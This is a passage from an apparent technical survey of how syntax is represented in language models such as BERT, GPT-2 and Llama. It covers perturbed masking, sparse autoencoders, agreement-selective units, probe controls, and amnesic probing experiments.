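A score of 1 means that the model continues as if the woman were the only possible subject, and 0 means that it continues as if the window were. GPT-2 averaged 0.94 without interference and 0.72 with the four attention heads redirected, so it still mostly favoured the true subject. On this measure, redirecting those four heads did not have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four random heads. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect, though only narrowly. The test used 48 sentences and one old model. Still, it shows that a head can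 follow a relation closely without the model depending on it, perhaps because other components carry the same information, as Timkey and Linzen say.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing attention heads for their effect on the output. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) compared pairs like "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked her". They copied one component's activation from one sentence into the other and measured how much the probabilities of a full stop and "her" changed. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, three attention heads in the middle layers stood out across seven constructions with a gap, including questions and relative clauses. Using the same method, they found no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as negation.

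Such effects are also more concentrated in some models than in others. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used similar replacements to study translation. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head could push the output towards the target language's syntax, while in mGPT the effect was more spread out. These methods need no trees, but someone has to construct sentence pairs that isolate the grammatical difference. Tracing how several components together produce agreement takes further interventions, which bear on whether models use the structure that probes find.

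### Hiding words two at a time

BERT learned to predict hidden words from their context, so one can also measure how much each word contributes to predicting each other word. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used these measurements to extract trees without training a probe.

To measure the effect of word j on word i, they first hide word i and record BERT's vector at its position. They then hide word j as well and record the vector at position i again. The effect is the distance between the two vectors:

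f(i, j) = ‖h_i(i hidden) − h_i(i and j hidden)‖

Hiding i first is important. Otherwise the vector at its position could simply reflect the word itself, and the context would make less difference.

Take "Buy fresh bread", with invented vectors of two numbers each. With "bread" hidden, the vector at its position is (4, 1). Hiding "fresh" too changes it to (1, 1), a distance of 3. Hiding "Buy" instead of "fresh" changes it to (4, 5), a distance of 4. Repeating this for each ordered pair fills a matrix:

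| Word whose vector we measure | Effect of also hiding "Buy" | Effect of also hiding "fresh" | Effect of also hiding "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | – | 1 | 5 |
| fresh | 2 | – | 6 |
| bread | 4 | 3 | – |

The matrix is not symmetric. Hiding "bread" changes the vector at "fresh" by 6, but hiding "fresh" changes the vector at "bread" by only 3. Wu and colleagues use this difference to find the direction of links, treating a large effect of j on i as evidence that i depends on j.

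If "Buy" is the root, there are three possible trees. Attaching "fresh" to "bread" and "bread" to "Buy" scores 6 + 4 = 10. Attaching both words to "Buy" scores 2 + 4 = 6, and attaching "bread" to "fresh" and "fresh" to "Buy" scores 3 + 2 = 5. The first tree has the highest score and is correct. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, so Wu and colleagues used Eisner's algorithm, which efficiently finds the highest-scoring tree without crossing links.

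Wu and colleagues' method reached a UUAS of 52.1% on 1,000 English sentences annotated in Universal Dependencies, compared with 39.9% for linking each word to the next. When the direction of the links also counted, the advantage shrank to 41.7% against 35.0%. Wu and colleagues concede that most of the relations they recovered were simple and local. Some of the errors reflect differences in annotation. In "on Sunday", for example, their method makes "on" the head, whereas the head in Universal Dependencies is "Sunday".

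Wu and colleagues argue that BERT has its own syntax, which need not match the one linguists use. To test whether this syntax is useful, they gave the extracted trees to a system that classifies opinions in reviews. With BERT's trees, accuracy was 76.0% for laptop reviews and 81.2% for restaurant reviews, compared with 76.1% and 81.0% with trees from an ordinary parser. With trees that simply linked neighbouring words in a chain, accuracy was 74.4% and 80.8%. The parser's trees did so little better than the chains, especially for restaurants, that this is a weak test of how good BERT's trees are.

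Wu and colleagues did not train the method on trees, but they did use treebank labels. In the parsing tests, they took the root of each sentence from the treebank. They also chose vector distance over a measure based on changes in probability because it agreed better with the treebank. The method does not transfer easily to models such as GPT-2, in which each word's vector depends only on what comes before it. Hiding a later word would not change the vectors of earlier words, so half the matrix would be empty.

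A more basic problem is that words can help predict each other without being grammatically linked. In "The doctor treated the patient", "doctor" makes "patient" more likely, but both words attach to "treated". Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) built spanning trees from the statistical dependences in a masked model and got a UUAS of 58.7%, slightly above the 55.9% of a classic parser that also learns without trees. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) directly tested the connection between grammatical and statistical dependence, and its results were less encouraging for parsing from a model's probabilities.

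*Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023), a later paper, makes more use of linguists' knowledge. It alters a sentence in three ways modelled on the tests linguists use to identify phrases, then compares the resulting vectors with the originals. This recovers phrases instead of links between words. The method needs no annotated sentences, but the alterations are based on an existing idea of what a phrase is.

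### Breaking an activation into features

Unlike perturbed masking, which starts from the relations between words, sparse autoencoders start from a single activation and are designed to break it into recognisable parts. Looking at the activation's numbers one by one rarely reveals these parts, because the same number often responds to unrelated things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) mention one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

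A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a feature, and its f says how strongly that feature is present. The vector b is a constant offset. The dictionary of features is much larger than the activation, but nearly all the strengths should be zero for any one word. A common training loss has a term for each requirement:

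L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation. The second encourages sparsity by penalising the sum of the feature strengths, none of which can be negative, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features reconstruct x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, which total 7. The third, which might stand for something like "plural subject", does so alone with strength 5, so its sparsity term is lower. Without that term, both solutions would have the same loss, and the autoencoder could copy the original numbers.

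The penalty also makes the reconstruction too small. In this example, if λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the third feature has strength 4.5 instead of 5. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this with a gated design, which separates the choice of features from the estimate of their strength. Another solution, the TopK autoencoder, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so its main loss needs only the reconstruction term.

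This training uses no grammatical labels, but people need them afterwards to work out which of the many thousands of features relate to grammar.

### Grammatical features

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model. They found features for plural nouns, for the plural subject of a main clause, and for producing a plural verb. After a prompt such as "the men in the park", these features made the model favour "are" over "is". Removing them from the activations at the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs instead.

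The corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, much as English adds "-s" to most plural nouns and nothing to singular ones. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They also found that only some of the number-related features on plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb, so a feature's label alone does not show what it does.

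Brinkmann and colleagues asked whether languages share such features. They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and of Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. To find the grammatical features, they trained probes on Universal Dependencies labels for properties such as number, gender and tense. They estimated which features most influenced each probe and kept the top 32 for each language and property.

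These sets overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature shared by at least two languages from Llama-3's activations, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group accounted for most of the drop.

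This experiment tested only what the probes use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the language model itself by changing single features while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and usually left its other properties alone. For some properties this often failed, and it sometimes produced nonsense, partly because they had to raise features well beyond their normal range. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the generated text.

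Not all grammatical features are shared across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists one that responds mainly to Bulgarian prefixes and endings. Features also don't always match the categories a linguist would choose. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found at least 15 separate features for the word "the" in one layer of a publicly available autoencoder. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that autoencoders trained without labels matched combinations such as "actor" as subject less well than autoencoders trained to match them. These mismatches are among several known failings that limit how much of a model sparse autoencoders can explain.

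Even a good grammatical feature usually gives less information than a parse. "Plural subject" describes a word's role but not which verb it belongs to. A sentence with two clauses can have two plural subjects, and a list of each word's features would not by itself show which subject goes with which verb.

### Units that respond to grammatical errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied the individual numbers in the residual stream, which they call units. They borrowed their method from neuroscience, where researchers locate brain areas for faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. They compared the units' responses to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP's 67 sets.

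For each set, they recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence. They then compared the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by a measure of how much the values vary. They kept the 1% of units with the highest t-values. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 3,072 units, so this selects 860 out of 86,016. The method doesn't need parse trees, but people must first decide which sentences are grammatical.

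The selection was consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units separately from two halves of the same set, 63% to 95% of them matched, averaged over seven models, compared with 1% expected by chance. They also compared units across three kinds of agreement: between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("this book", "these books"), and between a word like "herself" and the noun it refers to.

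| Sets compared | Average overlap of selected units (%) |
|---|---|
| Two sets on determiner–noun agreement | 68.9 |
| Two sets on subject–verb agreement | 40.3 |
| Two sets on agreement of words like "herself" | 23.1 |
| Sets on different kinds of agreement | 15.3 to 23.2 |
| A set on agreement and a set on another phenomenon | 5.7 to 8.2 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models, while many other groupings from linguistic theory are not. No unit was selected for all 67 sets, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar module.

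One control makes the result less clear. It replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. That is not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and it is higher than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to word changes in general.

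The overlap extends partly across languages. In Gemma-3-4B, agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by 10.0% on average, and those for English and Chinese by 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement. This fits Brinkmann and colleagues' finding of shared features, although most agreement units were specific to one language.

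To test whether the selected 1% of units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set them to zero and measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used to select the units. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1% of units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

The contrast with random units was also much smaller in two variations of the experiment. Setting 5% of units to zero lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for the selected units and 12.7 for random ones. When 1% of units were set to an average activation instead of zero, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points. This average was taken over all units, so it may have been an unnatural value for many of them, especially in GPT-2, where it was often far from zero. In each experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched off the units for one BLiMP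 set and tested the model on that same set. They did not switch off just the units that different kinds of agreement share, so the overlap is still the main evidence that these shared units support agreement in general.

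## Does a successful probe show that the model has learned syntax?

A structural probe can recover about four-fifths of the links in a treebank from BERT's activations. This could happen in two ways even if BERT hasn't learned syntax. The probe trains on hundreds of thousands of annotated links, so it might have learned to parse, using little from BERT beyond the identity of the words. Or the activations might contain cues that correlate with syntax, such as which words are close together or which things people usually eat.

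### Did the probe learn the task itself?

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, and Barez and colleagues now list it among the standards that a probing study should meet. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on a second, meaningless task, called the control task. If the real task is to predict parts of speech, the researcher creates the control task by assigning a random label to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might belong to class 7 wherever it occurs and "chased" to class 2. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

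Here are two imaginary probes trained on the same activations:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95 | 65 | 30 |
| Network with a hidden layer | 96 | 91 | 5 |

The network is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 96% is weak evidence about the language model. The linear probe is much worse at learning arbitrary labels, so its 95% probably depends more on how the activations are organised. A probe with low selectivity may have memorised the real task, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

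The more flexible a probe is, the greater the risk that its success reflects the probe rather than the model. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a complex enough mapping could make even a network with random weights appear to carry out an algorithm the researcher chose. The structural probe is one of the safer kinds because it is simple. For BERT-large, a 64-dimensional probe has 65,536 adjustable numbers and no hidden layer, and it applies the same matrix to every word.

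If the probe did most of the parsing, it should also have succeeded on the model trained on shuffled text, because Vigneaux and colleagues gave it the same annotated trees and the same number of dimensions there. Hewitt and Manning's result with an untrained LSTM layer complicates this argument, since the probe scored almost 60% even though the layer had learned no grammar.

Chen and Chin avoid the problem by design. The trees used to train their probe treat the three kinds of question alike, so the differences they found must come from the activations rather than the trees.

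### Is the information there, or is it easy to get at?

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in 2020, using information theory. A language model computes its activations from the sentence and nothing else. If T is the tree, S the sentence and H the activations, then

I(T; H) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the tree, but it can't add any. Take "I saw a girl with a telescope", and suppose that annotators attach "with a telescope" to "saw" in 60% of cases where they meet this sentence without context. No activation computed from those words can predict their choice better than the words themselves do.

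If the activations preserve enough to reconstruct the sentence, they contain as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself does. That holds for a trained model, for a random network that keeps the words and their order, and for the sentence written as a string of letters. On this view, the claim that activations contain syntax is trivial. Simple probes also become hard to justify, since a weak probe would only underestimate the information present.

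The inequality is correct, but mutual information ignores the work needed to extract the information. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original for someone with the key and unlimited time, but most readers would get nothing from it. The components of a language model are also limited in what they can extract. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying activations by fixed matrices, so the next layer can readily use a property that a matrix can isolate, but not one that is thoroughly scrambled. A model may therefore have learned to put grammatical information into a form that is easy to use.

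Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers use description length to measure how easily a probe learns labels from activations. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

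Suppose there are 800 labels with two equally common values, and compare two layers with invented costs:

| Block | Cost per label, layer A | Cost per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Next 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Last 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole message | 210 bits | 370 bits |

By the last block, the two probes are equally good. Each uses 0.1 bits per label, which means it typically gives the correct label a probability of about 93%. Layer A's message is much shorter because its probe needed fewer examples, a difference that final accuracy would not show. Without a probe, the message would take 800 bits.

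Measuring description length answers the objection by changing what a probe is supposed to measure. It can rank layers, or a trained model against an untrained one, but it gives no threshold for deciding whether a model has learned syntax.

### Sentences of invented words

Even a highly selective probe may be relying on something other than syntax. In "The chef ate the soup", a probe could link "ate" to "soup" because soup is something people eat. Ordinary treebanks contain many such pairs, so a probe that relied on them would still score well.

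Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested this in 2021 with Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The sentences keep English grammar but replace familiar words with invented ones, as in "The blorf snirked the plobs". An English speaker can tell from the word order, "the" and the word endings that the blorf did something to the plobs. Syntactic probes trained on ordinary text did worse on these sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues, in their 2025 study of where structural probes fail, treat this as evidence that probes may exploit shallow shortcuts.

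The drop shows that a score on ordinary text overstates how much abstract syntax a probe has found. It is less clear how much of the drop is due to the probe, because these words were also new to the language model, which may build a poorer representation of a sentence it can hardly interpret.

### Long links, deep links and surprising words

Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for other shortcuts. They trained structural and polar probes on the same treebank and three models as in their 2024 work on the polar probe. They tested the probes on the treebank and on 80,000 sentences generated from templates, which let them vary one thing at a time.

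Distance between words affected accuracy most. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun that the probe could confuse with the subject. Accuracy on the subject-verb link still fell by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, once the two were three words apart. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the polar probe depends less on surface cues because it also has to learn the labels.

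Deep nesting also reduced the probes' accuracy. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are adjacent, but accuracy on their link fell as more clauses surrounded it. In the treebank, the probes did no better than the raw activations on links whose head was ten steps below the root. Within a single nested sentence like the mouse example, however, the probes were more accurate on the inner links than on the outer ones. The inner links are deeper but shorter, so distance evidently affects accuracy more than depth does.

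The most awkward result is that, in sentences like this report's running example, "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra one displaces another, often the link between the preposition and its noun. In sentences with one phrase like "to the cabinet", wrong parses outnumbered right ones. The problem was smaller for BERT than for the models that use only the preceding words.

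The probe had more trouble when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The key to the cabinet". Earlier work had found the opposite effect in language models, which choose a verb form more confidently when the two nouns have the same number. The probe's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Diego-Simón and colleagues consider several causes, including the large share of adjacent links in the training trees, the restriction to a linear map, and real gaps in what the models encode. Language models usually get the verb right in these sentences, so I think the first two causes are more likely here than the third.

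The predictability of words made hardly any difference to the probes' accuracy. Predictability is usually measured by surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives a word based on the words before it. In the treebank, the probes found links between surprising words about as often as between expected ones. In the template sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was more surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was more surprising.

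This result and the results on invented words can both hold, because the two tests change different things. "Archbishop" is a surprising word after "The dog bit the", but it appeared many times in the model's training data. Its vector can reflect that it is a noun, that it refers to a person, and which verbs it tends to go with. The model has no such history with "plobs", so it has to assemble a vector from fragments of spelling and the surrounding sentence. A probe that depends on what the model has learned about a word in general would still work on "archbishop" but do poorly on "plobs".

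Surprisal also measures how unexpected one word is in its context, not how well a verb and its object fit together in meaning. A probe could therefore rely on such pairings even if surprisal had little effect. A better test of this would use familiar words in absurd combinations, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Diego-Simón and colleagues expect probes to handle nonsensical sentences better than long or deeply nested ones. Their results make this plausible for nonsense made of real words, but not for Jabberwocky.

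Even so, the probes captured more than how far apart words were in the sentence. Overall, they recovered far more links than a baseline that joined words by position, and more than the raw activations did.

### Some relations are much easier than others

The table below gives the approximate rank, in BERT-base, of several grammatical relations that Vigneaux and colleagues scored separately. The last column shows the greatest distance between the two linked words, excluding the longest tenth of the links.

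| Relation | Example | Recovery | 90% of links span at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "up to" | top | 1 word |
| Passive auxiliary | "was eaten" | top | 2 words |
| Adjective and noun | "red ball" | upper middle | 2 words |
| Clause as complement | "I think he needs cookies" | middle | 17 words |
| Noun and its relative clause | "the chef who ran" | lower middle | 9 words |
| Coordinated words | "cats and dogs" | lower middle | 13 words |
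| Adverbial clause | "the cookies burned because I forgot them" | bottom | 17 words |

The probe tended to do better on objects and other complements of verbs than on subjects, although its results for direct objects and ordinary noun subjects were close. Distance and the diversity of the words that can serve as the head best explained the differences.

Diversity here needs a special definition, because a hundred near-synonyms should count as less varied than a hundred unrelated words. Vigneaux and colleagues used an entropy that takes similarity into account:

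H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of a relation's links that have x as their head, and Z is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. If a relation has two equally common heads whose similarity is 0, the inner sum is 0.5 for each and H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for each and H is about 0.15 bits.

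They then fitted a formula to the scores of all 42 relations in the treebank:

score ≈ 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 M + 0.163 D

M is the average of the logarithm of the distance between the two words, and D is the spread of those logarithms. With natural logarithms, doubling every distance in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 percentage points, and one additional bit of head diversity lowers it by about 8. Greater spread raises the predicted score because, for a given average, relations with more varied distances tend to include many short links, which the probe finds easily.

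The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base and 61% to 75% in the other four models. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect.

Clausal complements are an exception to the effect of distance. They include some of the longest links in the treebank, but the probe's score on them stays almost flat as distance grows. This may be partly because their heads are often similar verbs, such as "say" and "think". A probe that only joined nearby words could not produce this flat score.

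Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on abstraction in language models. If a model represented "adverbial clause" as a fully general relation, it shouldn't matter whether the syntactic heads were similar. They suggest that attention heads often point from a dependent to its syntactic head, which is harder when the possible syntactic heads lie in many different directions. This is a conjecture, and they haven't connected their scores to any particular attention heads. The probe could also cause the effect, because a single matrix has to bring dependents close to every kind of syntactic head, which gets harder as those heads become more varied.

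The model trained on shuffled text helps to rule out the treebank or the scoring method as the source of the distance and diversity effects. If either were the source, the effects should also appear in this model, which had no word order to learn from. Instead, the coefficient for distance shrank from −0.252 to −0.002, and the one for head diversity became slightly positive. This evidence is limited, however, because the probe found so few links in this model that there was little variation to explain.

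The ranking of the relations also changed, with fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries dropping from the top to near the bottom. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that models learn these relations partly by recognising short, familiar sequences of words. If so, some of a normal model's highest scores are among the weakest evidence that it has learned syntax.

### Whose grammar is it?

Since a probe's score is relative to an annotation scheme, researchers can compare rival schemes. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) places function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries higher in the tree than Universal Dependencies (UD) does. In the UD tree of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "table" is the root, "keys" attaches to it, and "cabinet" attaches to "keys". In SUD, "are" is the root, "keys" and "on" attach to it, "to" attaches to "keys", and "cabinet" attaches to "to".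 Ignoring direction, the two trees share five of their eight links. A probe that extracted the SUD tree perfectly would therefore get a UUAS of only 62.5% when scored against the UD tree.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained probes on both UD and SUD in 13 languages. They used multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language, and combined the distance and depth probes to obtain directed trees. Probes using a weighted average of BERT's layers scored about 4 points higher on UD than on SUD on average. In Italian and Japanese, the gap exceeded 10 points in some layers. Basque leaned towards SUD, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference overall.

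Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the syntax in these models fits UD better for most languages. But SUD trees are also taller, with an average of 5.9 links from the root to the farthest word, compared with 4.2 in UD. UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages where this height difference was greater, with a correlation of 0.82. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that probes do badly on deep links, so UD might score higher just because its trees are shallower. The distance between linked words cannot explain UD's advantage, since that distance is slightly longer on average in UD.

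SUD is not harder to learn in general. Ordinary parsers that adjusted BERT's weights during training reached a UAS of 89.9% on UD and 89.6% on SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that BERT can support either analysis, and that the preference appears only when researchers limit themselves to what a linear probe can extract. That limit is legitimate under the argument from ease of extraction, but the result then shows only which tree is easier to recover, not which grammar is correct.

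Chen and Chin's experiment with phases pointed to distinctions that UD trees leave out. But their questions used different main verbs, which might explain why the pronoun and its verb lay closer together in "he ate" than in "him to eat". So they repeated the comparison with "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". The difference remained in all 13 models, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the main verb.

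They also measured the distance from "what" to the pronoun. In the theory they tested, "what" starts out as the object of "eat" and moves to the front of the question, crossing one phase boundary in "see him eat", two in "expect him to eat" and three in "think he ate". UD puts two links between "what" and the pronoun in all three questions, but the distance was greatest for "think he ate" in every model. The smaller predicted difference between the other two questions appeared in 10 of the 13 models.

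Replacing the activation at the main verb should therefore affect the two distances in opposite ways. A replacement from "think" should move "what" and the pronoun apart and bring the pronoun and its verb closer together. Eight models showed the full predicted pattern for replacements in both directions. A tendency for distances to grow with sentence complexity could not produce this pattern.

These results are better evidence that UD misses something than that Chomsky's theory describes these models. Phase theory is about which grammatical operations are possible, and makes no predictions about distances between vectors. Chen and Chin had to assume that words within a completed phase lie closer together, and they present this as one possible account. They also leave open whether the models use this structure when they choose words. The same question applies to UD trees, since Agarwal and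 colleagues found across 32 models that probe accuracy did not predict grammatical behaviour.

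## Does the model use the structure that probes find?

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, we might expect models whose trees are easier to recover to be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and a probe that picks the head of every word. They ran these probes on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and scored the trees, using UUAS for the two distance probes and UAS for the head-word probe. They then checked whether models with higher tree scores also picked the grammatical sentence in more of BLiMP's pairs.

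The two scores could rise together for reasons unrelated to syntax, since a model with richer activations might do better on almost any test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on a task that needs no grammar. The probe predicts the distance between two words' vectors in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. The two words always have the same part of speech, so the probe can't succeed by separating nouns from verbs.

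| Probe | All of BLiMP | Agreement of words like "herself" | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 (p = 0.117) | 0.165 (p = 0.019) | −0.108 (p = 1.0) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 (p = 0.157) | 0.173 (p = 0.002) | −0.119 (p = 1.0) |
| Head-word | 0.000 (p = 0.998) | 0.102 (p = 1.0) | −0.205 (p = 1.0) |
| Control | 0.127 (p = 0.165) | 0.025 (p = 1.0) | −0.343 (p = 0.178) |

Each entry is the slope of a line fitted through the 32 models. A slope of 0.133 means that models with a UUAS 10 points higher had, on average, a BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher. If the two scores were unrelated, a slope at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The control probe, which has nothing to do with trees, predicted BLiMP accuracy almost as well. For subject–verb agreement, where the tree should matter most, the slopes are slightly negative and could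 easily be due to chance.

The exception is agreement between a word like "herself" and its noun, where both distance probes predicted accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this result. The control probe also predicted accuracy on one set of grammatical tests, for irregular verb forms (slope 0.287, p = 0.009), so an isolated correlation doesn't show that syntax is responsible. They also ran many statistical tests, and their correction for this may not have removed every chance result. However, the slope for "herself" agreement barely changed when they added the control probe to the same regression, which supports the result.

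Agarwal and colleagues also chose four difficult BLiMP sets and checked only whether the structural probe found the critical edge, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". They counted a match when the probe found the link and the model chose the right sentence, or when both failed. In three of the four sets, most models had a match rate between 40% and 60%.

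Two unrelated outcomes would match about this often. If the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model is right in 70%, chance alone gives a match rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%.

### What a comparison between models can show

These results show that UUAS is a poor guide to which of two models is better at grammar. They are much weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses the syntax tree that a probe finds in it.

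Two models could both use a syntax tree to find the subject, and both choose the right verb 90% of the time, but have different UUAS. One might score 80% because it stores the tree in a form that a linear probe recovers well, and the other 65% because it stores the same tree in a form that the probe recovers less well. UUAS would not predict accuracy in this case, even though both models depend entirely on their trees.

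The slope is also uncertain. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with no relation, but also with one in which accuracy is 3 points higher for every 10 additional points of UUAS.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model, which avoids differences between models. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with clearly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right. But this comparison, like the one based on critical edges, assumes that when the probe misses a link, the model has missed it too. Diego-Simón and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that, since the probe often attached the verb to both nouns in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", which models usually get right.

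Settling the matter takes interventions, which Agarwal and colleagues did not make.

### Erasing a property

The bluntest intervention removes a property from the activations. In the running example, suppose a linear probe on the vector at "cabinet" finds a direction a, of length 1, that separates sentences with plural subjects from sentences with singular ones. To erase number from a vector h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along a:

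h′ = h − (h·a)a

In a two-dimensional example, a is (0.6, 0.8), and the vector at "cabinet" is (5, 0) in "The keys to the cabinet" and (1, −4.5) in "The key to the cabinet". Along a, the first vector has the value 3 and the second −3. After erasure, the vectors are (3.2, −2.4) and (2.8, −2.1), and both have the value 0 along a. If the model gets grammatical number from this direction alone, its choice between "are" and "is" should no longer depend on whether the sentence began with "keys" or "key".

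In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to the vectors in BERT's last layer. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in what remains. They therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on the result, and continued until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

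Erasing anything may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The property matters only if erasing it does more damage than removing the random directions.

With nothing erased, BERT guessed 57.0% of hidden words correctly. Accuracy fell to 33.3% after Elazar and colleagues erased information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, but only to 54.6% when they erased random directions instead. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT guessed "rotate" where the hidden word was "and", and "say" where it was "of".

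The results for phrase boundaries were very different. A probe was 85.5% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But erasing this information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. The last step of the prediction hardly uses the information, even though a probe can easily find it.

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much BERT depended on it. Six properties are too few to rule out anything but a very strong correlation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by removing attention heads from GPT-2. But it kept only 48 of the 144 heads, so it may have removed other information along with the target property.

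In the test with hidden words, the result for dependency labels, which matter most for syntax, was uninformative. Accuracy fell to 4.7%, but random removal lowered it by the same amount. The procedure had removed 820 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, which left nothing to compare.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection takes the average vector of the words with that label, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It removes 41 directions for dependency labels, compared with 779 for the original method in their replication. LEACE removes the same number as mean projection, but with a mathematical guarantee that no linear probe can recover the property.

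The table gives BERT's accuracy after each erasure, then after removing the same number of random directions. These figures come from a version of the test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94.1%.

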